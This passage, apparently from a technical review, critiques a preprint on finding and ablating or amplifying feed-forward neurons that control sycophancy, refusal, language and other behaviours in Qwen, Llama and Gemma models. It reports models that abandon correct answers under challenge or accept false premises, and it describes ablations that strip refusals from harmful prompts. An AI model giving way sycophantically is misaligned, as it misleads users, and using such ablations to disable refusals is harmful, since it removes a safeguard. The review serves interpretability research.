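| Qwen3.5-2B | Remove 20 neurons | Capitulates when challenged (30 questions) | 36.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Remove 50 neurons | Capitulates when challenged (30 questions) | 60% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Double 10 neurons | Corrects false premise (200 prompts) | 52% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | Double 10 neurons | Corrects false premise (200 prompts) | 49% | 63% |

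The 200 prompts come from TruthfulQA, a public collection of questions about common misconceptions.

Removing neurons therefore made the small model worse in the first situation and better in the second, where capitulation under challenge fell from 11 of 30 questions to none. With so few questions, the true rate after ablation could still be as high as about 10%, but the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If ablation had no effect and each changed answer were equally likely to go either way, 11 changes in the same direction would be about as likely as 11 heads in a row.

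In one example, the intact model correctly said humans have 46 chromosomes, then apologised when challenged and changed its answer to 48. With 20 neurons removed, it said it was absolutely sure of 46. The preprint reports this change on all 30 questions, but at most 11 replies can have switched from giving in to standing firm.

It is also unclear what counts as capitulation. The preprint describes the model as apologising for its correct answer and "sometimes" stating the wrong one, so some of the 11 replies may have contained an apology without a changed answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a large gap between conceding and changing the answer in OLMo-2 7B, an open research model, which opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

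The zero for false premises raises a similar question. When the user suggested that London was the capital of France, the ablated model opened with "Yes, that is correct." It then said that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. The reply is sycophantic if judged by its first word, but it also contains the full correction. Under the grading guide in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the grader weighs which part dominates, and such replies are often considered sycophantic because the explicit agreement misleads the user.

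The preprint doesn't give its rule for counting corrections. If only replies that opened with a correction counted, 0% means that the model stopped opening with one, and many of the 200 replies might still have contained the right fact. If a correction anywhere in the reply counted, the loss is much more serious.

Liu, Li and Wu interpret the Paris reply as factual knowledge from pre-training emerging once the trained template is gone. They measured the gap between "No" and "Yes" at each token of the reply and found that it fell to −4.55 at position 4, then rose to +4.02 at position 7, which they note is higher than the original +1.24. But neither "No" nor "Yes" is a likely next word in the middle of a sentence, so the gap there may not measure how strongly the model favours a correction. The reply's wording is better evidence that the model kept the fact, because it names Paris.

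### Second-guessing or a preference for "No"

Liu, Li and Wu explain the two effects by a single function, which they call second-guessing. In their account, the neurons push the model towards rejecting a claim in its context, which leads it to correct a user's false premise but also to abandon its own correct answer. Without the neurons, the model accepts the false premise and keeps the correct answer.

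A simpler explanation also fits the 2B results. The team selected the neurons for their effect on the choice between "No" and "Yes", so removing them makes "Yes" more likely. Answering "Yes" to a question with a false premise means agreeing with it, while answering "Yes" to "Are you sure?" means standing firm, and the ablated model's replies do begin "Yes, I am absolutely sure." Making "Yes" more likely would therefore make the model accept more false premises but back down less often when challenged, because of how the two questions are phrased.

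Rewording the challenge would distinguish the explanations. Suppose the model answers 46 and the user asks, "Isn't it 48?" The model should keep 46 if it has lost its tendency to second-guess itself, but should say "Yes" and accept 48 if it has only become more likely to say "Yes".

The Qwen3-4B results fit the simpler explanation less well. Removing 50 neurons from that model reduced capitulation from 60% to 16.7% (five of 30 answers). The model still expressed understanding for the user's confusion before defending its answer, and it never gave the blunt "Yes, I am sure" reply. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) likewise found that a single direction in the activations could control sycophancy but accounted for only part of the sycophancy that ordinary prompts produced.

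Lee's experiments partly test the second-guessing idea, though with a different kind of correction. Lee asked multiple-choice questions, challenged every answer without giving a reason, and measured how often models abandoned right answers and how often they repaired wrong ones. A general tendency to second-guess should affect both rates. On Qwen3-4B, adding a direction to the residual stream reduced the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to zero and the share of wrong answers repaired from 13.8% to 1.5%, which left overall accuracy unchanged.

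In that test the model had to answer without reasoning first. Lee then varied the length of the intact model's reply. With 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B repaired 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it repaired 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. Lee also trained a classifier on the activations to predict which wrong answers the model would repair. With short replies, its predictions also helped identify which right answers the model would abandon, but with long replies they did not. Second-guessing may therefore be a single function when the model must answer quickly and two separate functions when it has room to reason. Perturbation probing selects neurons by their effect on the first token, so it is more likely to find those involved in quick second-guessing.

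*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports another side effect of reducing sycophancy. In each of two models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to a mistaken user. The models deferred less, but they also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when a reliable source supplied the right one. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. The two behaviours therefore share only some of the weights they depend on.

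Those weights probably have a different function from the neurons in Qwen3.5-2B. Removing the weights made the models less responsive to claims in the prompt, whereas removing the neurons made Qwen3.5-2B accept false premises that it had previously corrected.

In its post, Unit 42 reports that 20 neurons were enough to stop the small model from falsely agreeing with users in multi-turn conversations. It doesn't mention that removing 10 of the model's sycophancy neurons eliminated corrections of false premises.

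### Doubling the neurons

Because removing sycophancy neurons harms correction, Liu, Li and Wu also tried amplifying them. They doubled the output vectors of 10 sycophancy neurons, so that a neuron that had added 0.7 to the gap would directly add 1.4. The 2B model then corrected 176 of 200 premises, up from 103. In a sample of 50 generated replies, the number labelled sycophantic fell from 16 to 1.

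The gain on Qwen3-4B was smaller and shrank on prompts less closely related to those used to find the neurons. It was 32 percentage points on the original 16 prompts, 28 on 50 held-out prompts and 14 on 200 TruthfulQA prompts. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 24 points for the TruthfulQA gain. The baseline is also uncertain, because the intact model corrected 9 of the 16 original prompts in this experiment but is listed as correcting 16 of 16 in the comparison of nine models. Either the prompts or the rule for counting corrections must have differed.

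Multiplying the neurons' output by five made the model's text less coherent. The preprint doesn't report how often this happened, so it is hard to judge how far a useful increase is from a harmful one. The scaling applies at every token of the reply, not only the first, which may be why a strong increase disrupts the rest of the text.

### Side effects the tests would miss

All the reported amplification tests use false premises. A model that answered "No" to everything would score 100% on them, so the rise from 52% to 88% does not show that the model became better at telling false claims from true ones. Doubling neurons that favour "No" could also make it reject true claims. If it wrongly rejected an additional 36% of true claims, its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims would not improve. The preprint reports no such test, although the perturbation step already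 pairs each false premise with a true counterpart that could be used in one.

This kind of overcorrection does occur with other methods. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models after ordinary fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy. When users corrected a model's wrong answer, the fine-tuned models accepted the right one only 27–47% of the time.

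The preprint also doesn't report what happens when someone challenges the amplified model. If the second-guessing explanation is right, doubling the neurons should make the model abandon its right answers more often. The 30 questions from the ablation experiment would be enough to test this if the increase is large.

For refusal, Liu, Li and Wu did not generate text after removing random neurons. They argue that a change in behaviour is implausible when the logit gap changes by less than 1%. That is probably right for most prompts, but it assumes that the gap predicts the replies, and generating text should test that assumption. They also mention 200 harmless prompts alongside the HarmBench test, but the results table covers only the harmful ones.

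The ablation and amplification results include no general capability benchmark. After Li and colleagues ablated their safety neurons, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 percentage points in seven models. Shapira and colleagues tested reading, factual knowledge and programming, and compared the results with those from removing random weights of similar size. They also checked that the models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, to make sure they had not simply become less able to use what they read. The same tests on Qwen3.5-2B would show whether 20 neurons can be removed, or 10 doubled, without damaging abilities unrelated to sycophancy.

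## When the method finds causal neurons and when it does not

Liu, Li and Wu ran perturbation probing on eight behaviours of Qwen3-4B, changing only the prompts and the token sets. They got a list of 50 neurons for each behaviour, but ablating those neurons lowered the logit gap for only two.

| Behaviour | What differs between the prompts | Layers of the neurons (0–35) | Effect of ablation on the gap | Opposition to pre-training, according to the team |
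|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Spelling of keywords | 29–35 | −64% | Yes |
| Sycophancy | False or true premise | 20–35 | −80% | Yes |
| Language | English or Chinese | 32–35 | 0% | No |
| Factual recall | The entity in question | 34–35 | 0% | No |
| Chain of thought | Complex or simple question | 34–35 | 0% | No |
| Maths | Digits | 31–35 | 0% | No |
| Tool use | Tool or no tool | 34–35 | 0% | No |
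| Code | Request for code or for an explanation | 34–35 | 0% | No |

Chain of thought means reasoning step by step before answering. The maths test appears to measure whether the model starts its reply to an arithmetic question with working or with a number, not whether the answer is correct.

The 80% figure for sycophancy may come from removing more than 50 neurons, because an appendix table also lists 80% for this model with 200 removed.

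The evidence for the six failures varies in strength. For language, it includes the 200-neuron ablation described earlier. With 200 factual-recall neurons removed, the model lost at most one of 16 answers, and amplifying the maths neurons changed nothing. For chain of thought, tool use and code, the preprint reports only the basic ablation on this model.

The result for code also depends on the model. On SmolLM3-3B, removing the code neurons made the model more likely to write code. Liu, Li and Wu conclude that these neurons suppress a tendency, learned in pre-training, to write code.

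### Opposition and routing circuits

Liu, Li and Wu explain the pattern by how post-training affected each behaviour. Post-training is further training, often on human preferences, that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. A pre-trained model tends to go along with requests and claims, and developers use post-training to make it refuse harmful requests and correct false claims. On their account, the old tendency remains in the residual stream while feed-forward neurons counteract it, so the tendency returns when a researcher removes those neurons. They call this an opposition circuit.

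A model that learns in pre-training to answer Chinese questions in Chinese needs no such correction. The team thinks attention across many layers produces this kind of behaviour, and calls the mechanism a routing circuit. If so, feed-forward neurons would react to the language of the prompt without determining the language of the reply.

Under this hypothesis, the method finds causal neurons only when post-training opposes a tendency learned in pre-training and feed-forward neurons produce most of that opposition.

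The explanation fits all eight results, but it's less clear that it predicted them. The preprint describes no measurement of opposition, so the labels in the table seem to be the team's judgement. If the team had fixed the labels before running the ablations, the chance of picking the right two behaviours by luck would have been 1 in 28, but the preprint doesn't say that they did. It is also inconsistent about tool use on Qwen. Its text says that this behaviour opposes pre-training but depends on attention, while its table lists no opposition. The condition about feed-forward neurons is also hard to check separately, because the main sign that such neurons carry a behaviour is that removing them weakens it.

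One could measure opposition by comparing the logit gap before and after post-training, since the gap should change sign if post-training reversed a tendency. For refusal on Qwen2.5-7B, Liu, Li and Wu report a gap of about +4 in the base model and about +16 in the instruction-tuned model. By this measure, post-training strengthened an existing preference for refusal. They suggest that the preference came from safety-filtered pre-training data.

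The +4 may not reflect refusal, though, because one of the refusal tokens is "I", which a base model can use to begin many other kinds of sentence. Herring and colleagues found that the base version of this model refused about 20% of 100 harmful prompts, while the instruction-tuned version refused 83%. Judged by these replies, post-training did change the model's usual response from not refusing to refusing.

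### What post-training changed

Liu, Li and Wu also compared the weights of the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. All the changes above a certain size were in the attention layers, and none were in the 50 neurons they had identified. They conclude that the neurons existed before post-training, which altered attention so that it sends refusal signals through them.

The lack of overlap adds no evidence, because a list of only attention weights can't include feed-forward neurons. The finding also depends on the size threshold, which the preprint doesn't give. Many small changes to a neuron's input weights can add up to a large change in its activation. A more direct test would copy the instruction-tuned attention weights into the base model and leave its feed-forward weights unchanged. If the gap rose from +4 to nearly +16, the changes to attention would be enough to explain the difference.

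Herring and colleagues compared activations instead of weights. They used their contrastive selection rule to list the 200 neurons in each model that best separated harmful from harmless prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, 82% of these were in the last three layers of the base model and 87% in the last three of the instruction-tuned one. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 72.5% and 58%. But the base and instruction-tuned lists shared only 17 of 200 neurons for Llama and 28 for Qwen.

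This turnover is compatible with the weight comparison, because a change in attention can activate different neurons without altering their weights. But it also occurs for behaviours that post-training doesn't oppose. When Herring and colleagues made the same lists for naming capitals and for subject-verb agreement, only 12–29% of the neurons stayed on the lists.

Ablation greatly reduced refusals in the instruction-tuned models but generally had little effect in the base models. Herring and colleagues conclude that post-training turned an existing structure into a gate for refusal. This comparison is limited evidence because four of the eight base models refused only about 5% of prompts or fewer before ablation, leaving almost nothing to remove. In Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that refused most often, ablation lowered the rate from 35% to 21%. Amplification is a better test because it could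 create refusals where there were none. Herring and colleagues report that it never made a base model refuse, which supports a change of function.

### The FFN/Skip ratio

Liu, Li and Wu propose a ratio, FFN/Skip, to predict whether ablation will work. FFN stands for feed-forward network, and "skip" is the connection that carries the residual stream past each layer.

FFN/Skip = |d_F · output of the last feed-forward layer| / |d_F · stream entering the last layer|

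Each dot product measures how far a vector extends along the behavioural direction d_F. Suppose the stream entering the last layer on the London prompt scores 20 along the direction from "Yes" to "No", and the last feed-forward layer adds 8. The ratio is then 8 / 20 = 0.4. Computing the ratio needs no extra runs of the model, because the scoring runs already produce both vectors.

A high ratio is supposed to mean that the last layer is still contributing much of the decision, so removing neurons can change it. A low ratio means the stream already contains the answer. Across 13 models, a straight line relating the ratio to the drop in the refusal gap accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). The team recommends ablation or amplification when the ratio is above 0.3, and adding the behavioural direction to the stream (direction injection) when it is below 0.2. They acknowledge that they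 took both thresholds from the results. The fit therefore doesn't show how well the ratio would predict the outcome on a new model.

The formula can mislead even when the measurements are accurate. Because it uses absolute values, the ratio in the example would still be 0.4 if the last layer contributed −8, which would push towards "Yes". The ratio can also become very large when the stream's score is near zero.

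A more serious limitation is that the formula counts neurons in all earlier layers as part of the stream. Suppose 15 of the 20 units in the stream come from neurons in the six layers before the last, and the last layer adds only 2. The ratio is 0.1, which is low enough to count against ablation, even though removing those earlier neurons could eliminate most of the gap. In Qwen3-4B, 12 of the top 20 refusal neurons are in layers before the last.

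It's also unclear which formula produced the R² of 0.81. The numerator of the printed formula includes only feed-forward output. But according to the preprint's discussion, the ratio captures the last layer's total contribution, including signals that attention passes on from earlier neurons, and a version with only the feed-forward part reached an R² of 0.52. Someone who follows the printed formula may therefore be using the weaker predictor.

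### Checking the ratio against the results

For seven models, the preprint gives both a ratio and the effect of removing 50 refusal neurons. Its study of direction injection lists some of these ratios again, often with different values.

| Model | Ratio, refusal study | Ratio, injection study | Drop in the refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 6.10 | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 34% |
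| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.33 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 0.43 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | not listed | 58% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 39% |

With the ratios from the refusal study, a straight line fitted to these seven models explains only about 13% of the variation in the drop. Ablation reduced the gaps of Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-4B by 58% and 39%, though it should do little in models with such low ratios. Both drops are larger than that of Llama-3.2-3B, whose ratio is about three times as high.

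Seven models are too few for a firm estimate, but the remaining models must fit the line much better to bring R² up to 0.81. One of them is Gemma-2-9B, where ablation had no effect. If the ratios of such models are also near zero, the ratio may mainly separate models in which ablation has an effect from those in which it has none. That would still be useful, but researchers couldn't use the ratio to predict how large the effect will be.

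The differences between the two columns of ratios matter because some are large. Qwen3.5-4B, which isn't in the table, has a ratio of 0.32 in one part of the preprint and 0.14 in another. A researcher using the ratio to choose an intervention would pick ablation based on the first value and injection based on the second.

Differences in the behaviours measured don't explain all the values. The ratio depends on d_F, so it can vary by behaviour, and the injection study was about language. But that study lists 0.57 for Qwen3-4B, which matches the preprint's refusal ratio, whereas the preprint's language ratio is 0.20. Refusal ratios don't fit all the values either, because the injection study lists 6.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose refusal ratio is 1.06.

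The preprint gives no ratio for five of the eight behaviours on Qwen3-4B, including factual recall and maths, so it can't show that the ratio would have predicted those failures.

### Differences between model families

Liu, Li and Wu describe refusal as concentrated in a few feed-forward neurons in Qwen, spread across the residual stream in Llama, and shielded in Gemma behind the second normalisation that follows each feed-forward layer. When comparing the families, they report a drop of 61% for Qwen3-4B, 39% for both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and zero for Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-4.

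However, the models don't divide neatly by family. Gemma-3-4B resembles Llama-3.2-3B more than it does the other Gemma models, and the drop for Qwen3.5-2B is smaller than for either Llama model. The team attributes some of these differences to how developers post-trained the models, but didn't test this by varying the training.

Normalisation can't fully explain the result for Gemma-2-9B either. Removing 200 sycophancy neurons from that model lowered the sycophancy gap by 58%, even though their output passes through the same normalisation. Liu, Li and Wu suggest that Gemma's neurons do favour refusal in earlier layers, but that attention cancels their contribution before the end of the network. Or the search may have picked the wrong neurons, since the simple coupling misranks neurons on Gemma. Liu, Li and Wu don't say whether they used the corrected coupling to choose them.

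Ablating a longer list of neurons does reduce refusal in Llama models. Herring and colleagues lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 90% to 34% by removing about 460 neurons, 0.1% of the total. On average, the rate fell by 62% in their four Llama models and by 78% in their four Qwen models, a difference in the same direction as the one Liu, Li and Wu report.

Those rates come from a classifier that looks for keywords. Herring and colleagues also had another language model score the content of the replies, with a higher score for more harmful compliance. The scores rose by an average of 6% for Llama and 31% for Qwen. Much of the effect on Llama may therefore be a loss of refusal phrases, as in the AdvBench test on Qwen3-4B.

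The families look more alike in how they represent refusal in the residual stream. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals of unsafe questions with refusals of questions whose answers the model doesn't know. For each type, it finds the direction that separates those questions from closely matched ones that the model should answer. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.79 in both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and at 0.71 in Gemma-2-9B. These results don't show which neurons or attention heads produce the directions, so the families could still differ there.

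### Causal neurons without opposition

The opposition hypothesis is too narrow to explain everywhere that causal neurons exist. Arora and colleagues found the roughly 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no post-training that could oppose anything. They also report supporting results for Gemma 2 9B, so small groups of neurons can control some behaviour in that model too.

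Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups without choosing the behaviours in advance. They worked on Llama-3.1-8B as follows:

1. For each of ten million prompts, find the neurons in each layer with the greatest estimated influence on the next token, using a gradient.
2. Group neurons that appear together on the same prompts more often than chance would produce.
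3. On new prompts, remove each group and check that the prediction changes substantially.
4. Restore the group, remove the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers, and check that the prediction stays nearly the same. (They always keep a few neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts.)

One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing the six greatly changed the model's predictions on most prompts ending in "an". The predictions stayed largely the same when the researchers kept the six and four of the generally influential neurons but removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. Other groups close brackets, copy names from earlier in the prompt, or help with addition and multiplication.

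These are ordinary skills that a model learns by predicting text, and nothing suggests that post-training opposes them. They are also the exception, since the groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for groups with shuffled members. Shilov and colleagues stress that failing to find a group doesn't show that none exists.

Several studies have found causal neurons for arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the sums correctly. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses both for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. For the August question, the model adds six to August's number, eight, to get 14, then converts 14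 to February.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three base Llama models the same sums as equations, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. Removing these shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

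They then took arithmetic problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

This does not directly contradict the zero for maths on Qwen3-4B, because getting a sum right is a different behaviour from how a reply begins. But it counts against the broader claim that neurons become causal only where post-training opposes pre-training. The hypothesis could still be right about when using signed importance and then removing 50 neurons is likely to work.

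### What a failed ablation can mean

If removing the listed neurons has no effect, the behaviour may have no small set of causal neurons, or it may have one that the search missed. The work on arithmetic suggests several ways the search could miss it.

Signed importance favours neurons close to the output, and all the maths neurons on Qwen3-4B came from its last five layers. The addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are a little past the middle of the model. Eight addition neurons that Shilov and colleagues tested as a group are in layers 18 and 19 of the same model's 32, counting from 0. Shilov and colleagues left the last two layers out of their search because important neurons were harder to isolate there, but four of the eight lists for Qwen3-4B come entirely from its last two layers.

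A list of 50 may also be too short. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) identified 4,587 neurons with the largest total effects on addition. About 700 of them accounted for 80% of the group's direct effect on the answer. So even if neurons were ranked perfectly by direct effect, the list would have to include hundreds of them to capture most of that effect, and it would still miss many that act through later layers.

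Restricting the search to one token can also hide causal neurons. When Liu, Li and Wu removed the refusal neurons they had found at the first token in Llama-3.1-8B, they counted none of the 16 replies as compliant. When they removed those found at one of the next three tokens, they counted 14. Removing the neurons found at all four tokens together produced only 1 compliant reply, which the preprint doesn't explain. In their study of neuron groups, Shilov and colleagues warn that searching only the last token misses mechanisms that work across several. In a sum, for instance, some neurons may process the numbers at earlier tokens while others combine them at the end.

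Zeroing may be the wrong intervention for language neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) also looked for these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. In its test of switching a language off, setting them to zero did not work, but setting them to −1 did. In Mistral-Nemo, the value had to be lowered to −2.5. Gated neurons can have negative activations, so zero may be too close to their usual values. But −2.5 may be lower than their activations ever go in normal use, in which case the result would show that the neurons can affect the language, but not that they normally do.

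Larger ablations can also change the output language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports deactivating 1,000 neurons thought to move the model's internal state towards the output language. LLaMA3-8B then wrote gibberish for many prompts, but sometimes it answered coherently in a different language, for example in English instead of Italian. The coherent replies are hard to explain as general damage, and they suggest that feed-forward neurons play some part in language choice, at least in that model.

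Liu, Li and Wu infer that attention carries six of the behaviours largely because ablating neurons did not affect them. The claim therefore needs separate evidence. Patching attention outputs between the English and Chinese versions of a prompt would test it directly.

A researcher can first predict the effect of an ablation by adding up −c × a for the listed neurons on the original prompts. If the predicted effect is close to zero, a failed ablation is expected and is little evidence about the neurons that aren't on the list. The researcher could then rank neurons by total effect, using attribution patching or RelP, and include earlier tokens where the prompts line up.

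### Direction injection

When ablation fails, Liu, Li and Wu propose changing the behaviour by adding the behavioural direction to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

new stream = stream + α × d_F

The researcher repeats this at the last token each time the model generates a new token, and doesn't need to identify any neurons. The number α sets the strength. For language, d_F is the average unembedding vector of five common Chinese characters minus that of five common English words.

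On Qwen3-4B, this switched the replies from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 benchmark prompts (95% interval: 98.0% to 99.6%). A reply counted if it had more than ten Chinese characters and was fluent and factually correct. On Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 99.0%.

The effect of injection depends heavily on the layer. When Qwen3-4B was asked "What is the capital of France?", injection at the first layer produced repeated characters. At layer 12, the model switched to Chinese but answered that the capital of Belgium is Brussels. At layer 18, it correctly named Paris in fluent Chinese, and from layer 22 onwards it answered in English as usual. Over 90 prompts per layer, injection worked between layers 9 and 22, with a peak success rate of 100%, and never worked from layer 24 onwards.

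Liu, Li and Wu infer that the language is already fixed by the later layers. The size of the injection could also explain part of the pattern, because they used the same α at every layer even though differences between prompts grow enormously through the network. The same injection may therefore overwhelm the stream in early layers and barely affect it in late ones. Scaling α to the length of the stream at each layer would separate the two explanations.

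The method worked on only 3 of 19 models, all from the Qwen family. According to the preprint, a model must have bilingual training, an FFN/Skip ratio between 0.3 and 1.1, and a single direction that represents the choice of language. The results only loosely constrain the limits on the ratio. The successful models had ratios of 0.49, 0.57 and 1.03, and the closest bilingual failure above them was at 3.50, so the upper limit could be almost anywhere between 1.03 and 3.50. Qwen3.5-2B failed despite bilingual training and a ratio of 0.43. The preprint gives no way to check for a single direction except by trying the injection.

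The conditions are also hard to reconcile with the earlier advice to use injection when the ratio is below 0.2. Six of the bilingual models had ratios below 0.2, and injection failed on all six. The advice may refer to the behaviour's ratio and the condition to the whole model's ratio, but the preprint doesn't make that distinction.

Injection did not work for maths, chain of thought, code or factual recall on any model. These failures are weaker evidence than the success with language, because the team tried strengths only up to 30 for these behaviours. Language switching began at about 30 and became reliable above 40, so a language test that stopped at 30 might have failed too.

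For maths, the team also tried injecting a direction calculated as the difference between the average residual streams for 20 prompts that should produce the target behaviour and 20 that shouldn't. They tested it at 13 layers and four strengths. The best setting produced the target behaviour on 2 of 20 prompts, the same rate as with no injection. They conclude that no single direction controls the behaviour, but two failed directions can't rule out all the others. The same test was inconclusive for the other three behaviours because the classifier mistook some repetitive or ordinary replies for successes.

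The injection used to change the language also affected refusal. Strengths up to 30 increased the refusal gap, but a strength of 50 roughly halved it. The preprint calls strengths up to 30 "therapeutic", but they are mostly too weak to switch the language, and the layer-by-layer tests used 50. The smaller gap at 50 may not mean that the model refuses less. If the team measured the gap with English tokens, it could have shrunk because the model was about to refuse in Chinese. Measuring the gap with Chinese refusal tokens and reading the replies would show whether the model had become less safe.
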